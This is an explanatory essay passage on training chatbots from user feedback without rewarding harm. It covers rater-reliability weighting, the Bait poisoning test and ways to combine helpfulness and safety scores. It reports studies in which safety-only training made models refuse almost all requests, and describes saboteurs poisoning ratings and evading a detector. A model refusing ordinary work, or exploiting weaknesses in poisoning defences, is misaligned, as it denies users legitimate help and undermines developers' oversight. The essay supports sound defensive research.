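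In the main experiment, a fifth of the prompts were harmful and had a reward function that favoured harmful responses. The rest came from a card game that tests arithmetic. Training raised the model's harmfulness score from about 7 to 28.6 without the defence, but the score stayed at 6.8 with it. Accuracy at the card game was 95.7% with the defence and 91.9% without. The protection was weaker and more variable when the harmless task was online shopping. The defence reduced the harmfulness score from 61.1 to 22.0 in that case, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs.

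The test missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful reward function had scored, but early in training it wrongly flagged about 75% of the harmless ones. The policy couldn't yet do the task, so its responses and the test responses usually all scored zero, and a $\delta$ of zero counts as a warning. These false alarms did little damage because reversing equal rewards changes nothing. A program that gave partial credit might be more vulnerable, because a false alarm would then reward the policy's worst attempts.

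The researchers also tested the defence against a customer who knew about it and changed the scores to evade it. In the worst case, the test missed about 30% of the harmful groups. But with the default of six test responses in a group of 24, the final model was no more harmful.

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues tested Bait only on fairly small models, with up to 8 billion parameters. The same AI judge supplied the harmful rewards and measured the harm afterwards. The method can detect only the kinds of harm in its test responses. A reward function that favours flattering bad advice might still give a low score to instructions for a crime, so a test that used only such instructions would miss it.

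Bait evaluates each group of responses separately and keeps no record of the customer. A company could combine the results and stop serving a customer whose groups keep failing, but treating groups separately has the advantage that the customer's sound rewards still count, just as the stalker's view of a recipe still matters.

A developer can use the same idea with paid raters by mixing in comparisons with known answers. Ju and colleagues planted one conversation with a known answer among their crowdworkers' tasks, and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Cai and Li point out that such checks don't suit ordinary users, because a company can't control what they ask. A company would also struggle to justify showing users harmful responses just to see whether they approve.

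### Good on some subjects, bad on others

A nurse may be excellent at judging answers about wound care but poor at judging answers about tax, so a single weight for all her ratings will be too low for wound care and too high for tax. Raters' attention also varies. Cai and Li assume that a user is equally attentive to every prompt, but suggest that people may read long answers less carefully than short ones.

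The obvious remedy is to keep a separate record for each subject. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work in which a rater's expertise depends on the situation. But separate records are short. If a rater agrees with a trusted standard in 160 of 200 ratings, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74% to 85%. If the same 200 ratings are split equally across 20 subjects, each record has only ten ratings. Agreement in eight of those ten gives an interval from about 44% to 97%, so the rater could be nearly perfect on that subject or no better than chance.

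A developer can reduce the problem by starting with the rater's overall record and moving away from it only as evidence accumulates about how well they rate a particular subject. This should work well for the nurse. But it would give too much weight to the stalker's ratings of stalking plans, because he has made few of them and his overall record is good. In his case, it is better to base the weight on the output than on who rated it.

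### New accounts

A new account has no track record. If the developer gives its ratings full weight, a saboteur whose ratings no longer count can open another account and start again, but giving new accounts no weight means ignoring honest newcomers.

Suppose the developer starts every account with ten imaginary ratings, five right and five wrong. The estimated accuracy is then 50%, which gives a reliability weight of zero. After ten real ratings, nine of them right, the estimate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the weight is 0.85. After 100 real ratings with 90 right, the weight is 1.85. A saboteur who replaces an account now loses all the trust the old one had earned. But a person who rates two answers a year, and gets both right, has a weight of only 0.34 after a year. The chatbot would learn mainly from people who rate a lot, who may want different things from everybody else.

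People who want to poison the feedback can also behave well until the developer trusts them, so a good record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when the rater has a motive to build one.

### Dissenters who look like trolls

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability, but some people disagree because they know something that others don't. Suppose a phrase is a friendly greeting in one dialect, and people who don't speak the dialect take it for an insult. The phrase appears in 30% of the texts that the dialect's speakers rate. The speakers disagree with the classifier on 90% of those texts and, like everyone else, on 5% of the rest. Overall, they disagree about 30% of the time, compared with 5% for other raters. If the threshold for per-user removal is 25%, the developer loses all the speakers' ratings, including the 70% on texts without the phrase. The classifier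 then learns about the phrase only from people who misunderstand it, so the next speaker who rates texts will look even less reliable.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, describes models that give each rater a single number for how closely their choices follow one shared set of scores. It also notes that raters may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A single number can't separate these differences, so somebody who reads carefully but has different values will get a low number, just like somebody who hardly reads at all.

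*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a reliability score based on whether a rater's answers stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. This score could help separate careless raters from those who really disagree. Speakers of the dialect would score well because they would call the phrase friendly every time, while a careless rater would score badly. The developer could then lower the careless rater's weight and treat the dialect speakers' ratings as a real difference of opinion.

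Repeating questions costs money, though, and a disciplined saboteur can be as consistent as anybody. To tell sabotage from dissent, a developer has to look at what people disagree about and why. A group's unusual ratings are useful evidence if they concern one phrase and the members can explain what it means, but not if the group approves of every response that recommends mixing bleach with other cleaning products.

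Dissenters matter especially when an output pleases many people and hurts a few. Suppose the classmate in the cruel story and two of her friends rated it thumbs-down, against 21 approvals. If such stories were common, a method that treated the majority's rating as correct would give these three less weight each time they objected. Testing raters on items with known answers wouldn't have this effect, because the three could pass as easily as anyone else.

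## How do reward models keep approval from outweighing harm?

The 21 pupils who enjoyed the cruel story about their classmate rated it honestly, so checking raters' reliability wouldn't remove their approvals. A developer can instead keep these ratings at full weight and limit how much they can raise the reward. The reward model still learns that people like the story. A second model scores the story's safety, based on a harm judgement from people, a written policy or a classifier, and a rule combines the two scores into the reward used to train the AI.

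### Why keep two scores?

Training one reward model on the comparisons about both helpfulness and harm would be simpler, but the developer couldn't then set the trade-off between the two, because the model would learn it during training.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this with 54 small reward models. They trained each of six language models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together, using three random seeds for each version. They then measured how often each reward model gave the highest score to the better response to a test prompt.

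The models trained only on harmlessness mostly learned to give refusals high scores. In one safety test, they were right on 98.7% of the requests that a chatbot should refuse, but on only 5.8% of those it should answer. The mixed models often did worse than the specialist for the task. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, of the test items at least one specialist got right, the mixed model also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

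The mixed models did well on easy distinctions, keeping 87% of the specialists' correct choices on offensive requests. They kept only 33% on Do Not Answer, another set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. The harmlessness specialists got 89% of this set right, so the mixed models must have preferred the worse response to most of these requests. Approval can therefore outweigh harm within a single mixed model before the developer applies any rule.

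The measure is harsh on the mixed model because it counts an item as correct if either specialist gets it right. If the specialists always disagree, one of them is always right, so the mixed model is compared with a perfect score. The models were also small, and all three kinds scored only about 50% on ordinary chat. A larger model might separate the two goals better.

However, Tanwar and Atanasova found a likely cause inside the models. Nearly half of the neurons (individual computing units) that they linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model pushed its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness specialist or a harmlessness specialist. Even when the mixed model ranked two responses correctly, it usually scored them closer together than a specialist did, so a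 policy trained on its scores would learn a weaker preference.

Asking raters for two separate judgements also produces better data. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the policy more helpful, but reduced harm much less than training on the separate judgements.

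Meta also used two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbot, one for helpfulness and one for safety, partly because it suspected that the tension between these goals would confuse a single model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and the safety model on 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the helpfulness model was right on 62.8% and the safety model on 64.5%. The helpfulness model had also trained on safety data, and a tenth of the safety model's training mix was helpfulness data, which helped it choose between two safe responses.

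With two scores, a developer can also use a different judge for each. When *RMB* tested AI models from 2024 as judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at picking the most helpful of several responses (70.5% correct), but it picked the most harmless one only 51.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 63.9% on helpfulness and 68.2% on harmlessness.

### Adding the scores

Suppose a user asks how to find the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact. Response A gives a method for tracing her. Response B explains how to send her a letter through a solicitor without learning where she lives. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

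| | Approval ($a$) | Safety ($s$) |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

$$R = w\,a + (1-w)\,s$$

With a weight of 0.7 on approval and 0.3 on safety, A scores 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 and B scores 0.35 + 0.285 = 0.635, so the policy learns to trace the former partner. A scores higher than B whenever the weight on approval is above 0.68.

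Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that when rewards are summed, a very good score on one property can make up for a bad score on another. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating a good reference response on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Another has a 99% chance on one property and only a 45% chance on the other. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, although only the first response is good on both properties.

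The choice of weights also depends on how widely each model's scores vary. If an update to the safety model halved the gap between its scores for A and B, the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would increase A's lead from 0.025 to about 0.15. A developer who retrains either model therefore has to check the weights again.

A sum can still be strict if the safety weight is large enough. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a training method for models that read images and can ask the user clarifying questions. Its reward is

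$$R = w_s\,\text{safe} + w_h\,\text{helpful} - w_o\,\text{over-refusal} + w_e\,\text{efficiency},$$

where the efficiency term rewards asking fewer questions. Safety is either 0 or 1, and helpfulness and efficiency can't exceed 1. If $w_s$ is larger than $w_h + w_e$, an unsafe answer to a harmful request can never outscore a safe one, however helpful it is. The paper also reports that $w_s$ must be much larger than $w_o$. When the two were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely.

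Another option is to change the weights with the prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. If the prompt is only sensitive, safety earns 0.5 and complying earns 1. This discourages over-refusal, but it relies on sorting the prompts correctly. If the request for the address were wrongly labelled as sensitive and the points were simply added, a method for tracing the woman would earn 1 point for complying and a safe refusal only 0.5.

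### Letting safety override approval

A gate ignores the approval score whenever the safety score is too low. Meta's rule in *Llama 2* was

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } s < 0.15\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the score from the helpfulness model, and the tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe response. A's safety score is below 0.15, so A gets 0.1 and its high approval has no effect. B gets 0.5 on an untagged prompt and 0.95 on a tagged one, so it scores higher than A either way.

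Meta chose the threshold using its safety test data. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would be rewarded for approval alone. If A's safety score had been 0.16, its reward would have been 0.9, well above B's.

Tagging a prompt closes this gap because approval is then ignored. But the policy misses most of what it could learn from approval on that prompt, such as which of two safe answers people find clearer.

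Switching between two scores can also reward a harmful response more than a harmless one. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt are a harmful plan with a safety score of 0.14 and a harmless but useless answer with an approval score of 0.05. Those scores become the rewards, so training favours the plan. A developer can avoid this by giving unsafe responses a lower reward than almost any harmless response would get.

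*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses a rule of this kind:

$$R = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,a) & \text{if the response is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,a) & \text{if it is a refusal}\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The approval score comes from a helpfulness model with a wider scale than 0 to 1. An unsafe response scores at most −10, however much people would like it. A refusal scores at most −5, which normally puts it above an unsafe response but below a harmless attempt to help.

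The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this rule and separately with a reward for safety alone. They tested both versions on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The table shows the results when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. Two other AI models judged safety. The last column is the win rate on a general chat test.

| Training reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusal rate | Chat win rate |
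|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety alone | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Capped approval | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

When trained on safety alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. With capped approval, it refused less than before training and was much safer. How much safer depends on the judge: Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the model's responses as unsafe, and WildGuard only 1.9%. The cap on refusals may explain some of the remaining harm. All the training prompts came from harmful categories, so the rule penalised refusals even where they were reasonable.

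Gates with several conditions are easy to get wrong. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) trains a model to state a plan for handling a request before it answers. A safe answer earns 2 points after a correct plan but loses 0.5 points after a wrong one, so that a model can't succeed by refusing everything without recognising the danger. An unsafe answer loses 2 points after a correct plan but gets 0 after a wrong one, so under this base reward a model that has misjudged the danger does better by answering unsafely.

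*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses an AI judge to reward refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and sets the reward to zero if the response is badly formed. As with Meta's tags, approval of a harmful answer adds nothing to the reward as long as the prompts are labelled correctly.

### Limiting the average harm

Dai and colleagues set a limit on average harm and adjust the weight on harm during training to meet it. Their reward model predicts which response people find more helpful. A separate cost model predicts which response is more harmful, and also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

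An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no meaningful zero, but setting a limit requires one. The cost model defines zero by treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Harmful responses should therefore have costs above zero and harmless ones below.

The goal is to make average approval as high as possible while keeping the average cost $c$ at or below a limit $L$:

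$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le L$$

It is hard to train directly on a condition like this. The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price on harm, called the multiplier and written $\lambda$. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes responses, and the two models score them for approval and cost.
2. The training algorithm makes responses with a high $a - \lambda c$ more likely.
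3. The developer's program compares a running average of the costs with the limit.
4. If the average is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises. If it is below, $\lambda$ falls.

To apply this to the two responses about the address, let the cost be one minus the safety score, so that A costs 0.9 and B costs 0.05. B wins when

$$0.5 - 0.05\lambda > 0.9 - 0.9\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.4}{0.85} \approx 0.47.$$

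The weighted sum with 0.7 and 0.3 ranks responses as a fixed multiplier of 0.43 would, which is slightly too low. Here the multiplier can rise until B wins. The update is

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost} - L),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the policy writes A and B equally often, so the average cost is 0.475. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a multiplier that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.42, 0.45 and then 0.48. After three updates, training favours B.

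Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

The improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new ratings in each round and added prompts the previous version had failed on. A fairer test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did less well than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, which used only one small model.

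A limit on average harm does not protect every person. The researchers first applied the limit to every response, but switched to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. With a limit of 0.2, a policy can write A 17% of the time and B the other 83% and still comply.

The problem gets worse when the average covers many subjects. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for a former partner's address, the policy always answers them with A, and every other response has a cost of 0.05. The average cost is about 0.09, well below the limit, so the multiplier falls. The low costs of harmless responses, such as recipes, have offset the high cost of help with stalking. A stricter limit reduces this effect, and in the last two rounds Dai and colleagues required an average cost of −3, well inside the harmless range. A developer could also set a separate limit for each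 subject, so that low costs on recipes couldn't offset high costs on other subjects.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI took another approach for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety:

$$R = h \times s$$

If we use approval as the helpfulness score, A's reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B's is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so B ranks higher. A response with a safety score of zero gets zero reward, however helpful it is. Both scores must stay between 0 and 1, because raw Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, and two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

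The safety score is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. A response can help directly by doing what the user asked, or indirectly by offering safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. A trained grader supplies the helpfulness score, so the method limits the reward a response can get for predicted helpfulness and was not tested on users' own ratings.

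Multiplying helpfulness by safety might work much less well if the helpfulness scores came from users' ratings. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Pasch analysed, an ethical refusal had about a 13% chance of beating an average opponent under the Bradley–Terry model, and an ordinary answer had about 52%. If these were the helpfulness scores, a perfectly safe refusal would earn 0.13, and an ordinary answer with any safety score above 0.25 would beat it. Multiplying the scores protects people only if some safe response also scores reasonably well for helpfulness.

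Yuan and colleagues compared this training with OpenAI's earlier method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse. The first comparison used two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The second used two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. An AI grader checked every response for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

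In the matched pair, the new training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on other prompts. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point, mainly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

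| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: old training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: new training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

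The matched pair is good evidence for the new training as a whole, but it can't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed. OpenAI also changed the examples that the model learned to imitate, which now included partial answers and refusals with alternatives. Nobody compared the product with a weighted sum of the same scores. The reward gave credit for safe alternatives, so it's unsurprising that the model did better on a rating scale that did too. The human reviewers' preference is stronger evidence because they applied their own standards.

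Wang and colleagues had already proposed a close relative of the product:

$$R = \ln \sigma(r_h - r_h^{\text{ref}}) + \ln \sigma(r_s - r_s^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_h$ and $r_s$ are the raw scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference scores are those of responses that are good enough. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Each term is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats its reference. If the two judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on both measures.

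Taking the logarithm penalizes very low scores more heavily. If A and B start out equally likely, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is set to 1, the plain product makes B about 1.5 times as likely as A, while the logarithm makes it 5.3 times as likely. The logarithm also adds little reward for improving a response that is already good, so extra approval soon has little effect. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely with raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with this rule. In experiments with a small Google model, the rule was better than adding raw scores at producing responses that were both helpful and harmless.

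OpenAI still used the term "safe completions" for its safety evaluations in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. The evaluations measure how often responses follow the safety policy, and don't show whether OpenAI still calculates the training reward by multiplying helpfulness and safety scores.

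### Borderline harm

All these rules score B above A with suitable settings, but that case is easy because A is plainly harmful. Suppose instead that the user asks what a former partner has been doing lately. Response C, which explains how to look through her friends' public posts, has an approval rating of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6. Response D, which suggests asking a mutual friend whether she would welcome contact, has an approval rating of 0.5 and a safety score of 1.

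| Rule | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.65 | C |
| Meta's gate, untagged prompt | 0.9 | 0.5 | C |
| Meta's gate, tagged prompt | 0.6 | 1 | D |
| Multiplier of 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.5 | C |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.5 | C |

Only the gate for tagged prompts favours D, because it ignores approval. The multiplier would have to exceed 1 for D to win, more than twice the value that was enough to beat A. With the product, a response with an approval of 0.9 beats D as long as its safety score is above 0.56. Approval can therefore still outweigh some harm, and a policy trained for long enough will learn to produce responses that people love and the safety model marks down only slightly.

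A better safe answer makes it harder for C to win. If the developer improved D until its approval was 0.8, C would need a safety score above 0.89 to win under the product. Rewarding indirect helpfulness encourages better safe answers, since the policy can get a higher reward for a useful safe answer than for a bare refusal.

The developer could also square the safety score, which reduces C's reward to 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32, well below D's 0.5. But squaring also magnifies the safety model's mistakes. Suppose it gives the crime novelist's harmless poisoning scene a score of 0.8, and readers' approval is 0.9. A vaguer version that nobody could mistake for instructions gets a safety score of 1 and an approval of 0.6. The better scene has the higher reward under the ordinary product, 0.72 to 0.6, but squaring the safety score lowers its reward to 0.58, so the policy learns to write worse fiction.

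## Who decides that an approved output is harmful?

The novelist's poisoning scene lost out because the safety model scored it too low, and no rule for combining scores can correct a wrong score. Developers need a reliable judgement of harm that doesn't depend on the approval itself. They usually get it from trained raters, a language model that applies written rules, or a classifier.

### Trained raters

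*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI collected harm judgements from people for an experiment. The raters, who had spent several months applying rules similar to the experiment's, generated four responses to each sensitive prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. If the rules called for a refusal, a brief apology and a clear statement that the chatbot couldn't help earned 7, a long-winded refusal earned less, and any forbidden content earned 1.

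Such ratings are expensive because staff have to audit a sample every week, and a change in the rules can mean collecting the ratings again. Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking replies to requests about self-harm, some preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

Even sound ratings can produce a bad model if the mix of examples is unbalanced. The first policy that OpenAI trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model's data had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, although the safety ratings made up just 1% of its data. The researchers had to add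 bad refusals by hand and retrain the model.

### Written rules applied by a model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human harm labels with a language model's judgements. The researchers wrote 16 principles. For each pair of responses, they picked one principle at random and asked the model which response better fit it, for instance which was less harmful. They used the model's probabilities for the two responses as the label, so a 70–30 judgement was not rounded to 100–0. This produced about 183,000 comparisons without human harm labels, though people still supplied the helpfulness comparisons.

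The method had its own problems. Policies that trained for too long became harsh, or ended their replies to sensitive prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the model reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, it was almost certain every time, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Mu and colleagues also object that general principles leave the model to decide what is harmful.

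Their alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, splits the rules into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the training reward becomes

$$R = r_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

A program chooses the weights $w_i$ so that responses rank in the order the rules require. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The grader has to be a capable model, though. The largest they tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

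Researchers on the team then compared three trained models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With trained raters' safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules avoided most of the over-refusal, but let through some forbidden content that the trained raters' version blocked. The evaluators knew OpenAI's policy well, so the test measured how closely each model followed that policy, which could itself be wrong. The method also suits some harms better than others. A grader can easily check for an apology, but it's much harder to write a rule for when a chatbot should tell somebody that a quarrel was their own fault.

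Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers now define harm in safety policies, constitutions or model specs. A document that tells a chatbot how to behave may still be too general for judging borderline cases. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe more detailed documents they use at Cisco, which sells AI security tools. Each category of harm has its own document with definitions, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, the team treats this as a sign of a gap in the rules, and a person decides how to fill it.

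With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the long documents, the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3. A small, cheap model, GPT-5.4 Nano, disagreed roughly ten times as often, so the developer has to pay for a strong model to read hundreds of lines for every verdict. Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

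### Classifiers

A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to classify or score responses quickly. It usually uses little enough compute to check every response that a policy generates in training, but it learns the mistakes in its labels and may need retraining for a new rule.

Different classifiers can give quite different verdicts. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

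$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two judges who each call a random 10% of responses unsafe will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is 0. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that look up documents before answering, the classifiers Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the two pairs that included ShieldGemma had only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, and was more likely to flag ones about chemical weapons and explosives. A developer who relied on it might keep rewarding phishing emails while discarding approvals of harmless chemistry lessons.

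A classifier must also judge the response, not just the request. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 1,535 were harmful. Labels for the prompt alone often differed from labels for the whole exchange, mostly because a model had answered a malicious prompt safely. A filter based only on prompts would discard approvals of the reply that suggested writing to a former partner through a solicitor, which is the kind of answer the developer wants to encourage.

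### Why trust safety raters over users?

Safety raters are also people giving ratings. A sceptic might say that if users' ratings need checking, so do the safety raters' verdicts, and the verdicts of whoever checks the raters. Using a model to judge harm doesn't avoid this regress, because people wrote its rules or labelled its examples.

Safety raters may have no stake in the request, unlike most users, but they have other interests, such as finishing quickly. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, then discarded the work of 19 for reasons such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

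Guidelines are a better reason for trusting safety raters, because a rater who follows them reports whether a response breaks a written rule, while a thumbs-up shows that the user liked it. A stalker can be right that a plan is good and the rater right that it breaks the rule, so the developer doesn't have to decide which of them is the better judge. However, somebody still has to choose the rule. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already discussed and settled the policy. Anthropic's researchers admit that they chose their 16 principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and think a larger group should revise them.

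Developers can also ask several people to judge the same response. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Majority voting corrects for carelessness, but not for a mistake or prejudice that most of the raters share.

These replies end the regress with a decision for which the company can be held responsible, not with a proof that the final verdict is correct. But training on users' approval at full weight is also a decision by somebody at the company, and it is harder to criticise because nobody has to write down a reason.

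### How far do safety raters disagree?

The 104 people who remained in Aroyo and colleagues' study all judged the same 350 conversations, as did in-house safety experts. The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

With 104 raters per conversation, individual mistakes should mostly cancel out, so adding raters wouldn't close the gap between them and the experts. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard. They also define the guidelines that raters use, so they are good judges of what the guidelines mean, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether the guidelines are right.

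The figure would probably be lower for ordinary conversations, because people in the studied conversations had tried to provoke the chatbot and the researchers deliberately chose a balance of safe and unsafe examples. A rater was counted as judging a conversation unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, some of which covered political bias and the promotion of brands. People who disagree about those topics may still agree about others, such as stalking.

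Other studies find that raters rarely disagree completely. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people graded the harmfulness of responses from eight model releases. They differed mostly over whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful at all, and almost never gave grades from opposite ends of the scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used harder, borderline prompts that a strong classifier had misclassified. The raters' kappa was only 0.55, but those who disagreed were usually one step apart on a four-point scale.

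A one-step disagreement can still matter a great deal if the developer uses a gate, because it may decide whether the approval counts at all. With a graded score, like the one OpenAI used for safe completions, a small disagreement changes the reward only slightly.

Models may apply complicated rules more consistently than people. Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three leading models the same long documents. On non-violent crime, a broad category that includes drug manufacture and copyright infringement, the people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. On hate speech, which is easier to define, the people disagreed on 23 and the models on 13.5. Some of the people's errors were simple, such as filing a conversation under financial harm and forgetting that it could also count as non-violent crime, or flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target.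 But this comparison concerned whether the user intended harm. A developer weighting approvals needs to know whether the response was harmful, and the models' advantage might be smaller there.

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish mistakes in doing the task, vague rules and real differences in values. Better training can reduce mistakes and clearer wording can fix vague rules, but a difference in values calls for discussion about whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three causes alike and, like a filter for trolls, may silence a minority.

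To find the cause, they fit a simple model to each rater's past verdicts. The model uses the concepts a text mentions, such as ammunition, to predict whether the rater will call it unsafe. If two raters' models respond differently to the same concept, the developer knows which rule to discuss with them. In tests on AI raters, these models predicted more than 80% of verdicts correctly. The method also doesn't require raters to explain their verdicts. Such explanations take time and often don't match how the raters really decided.

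### Missed harms and false alarms

Suppose a developer has 10,000 approvals, of which 100 are for harmful responses. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 90 | 495 |
| Kept | 10 | 9,405 |

The harmful share of the remaining approvals falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But 85% of the approvals that the filter discards are for harmless responses, simply because there were so many more of those to begin with. If $b$ is the harmful share at the start, $c$ the share of harmful responses that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

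$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,f}.$$

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 3.7% of the responses were harmful. At that rate, 41% of the same filter's flags would be correct, compared with 95% on a subject where half of the approved responses are harmful. A developer can therefore act on flags with much more confidence on subjects where harm is common, such as tracing a former partner, than on those where it is rare, such as recipes.

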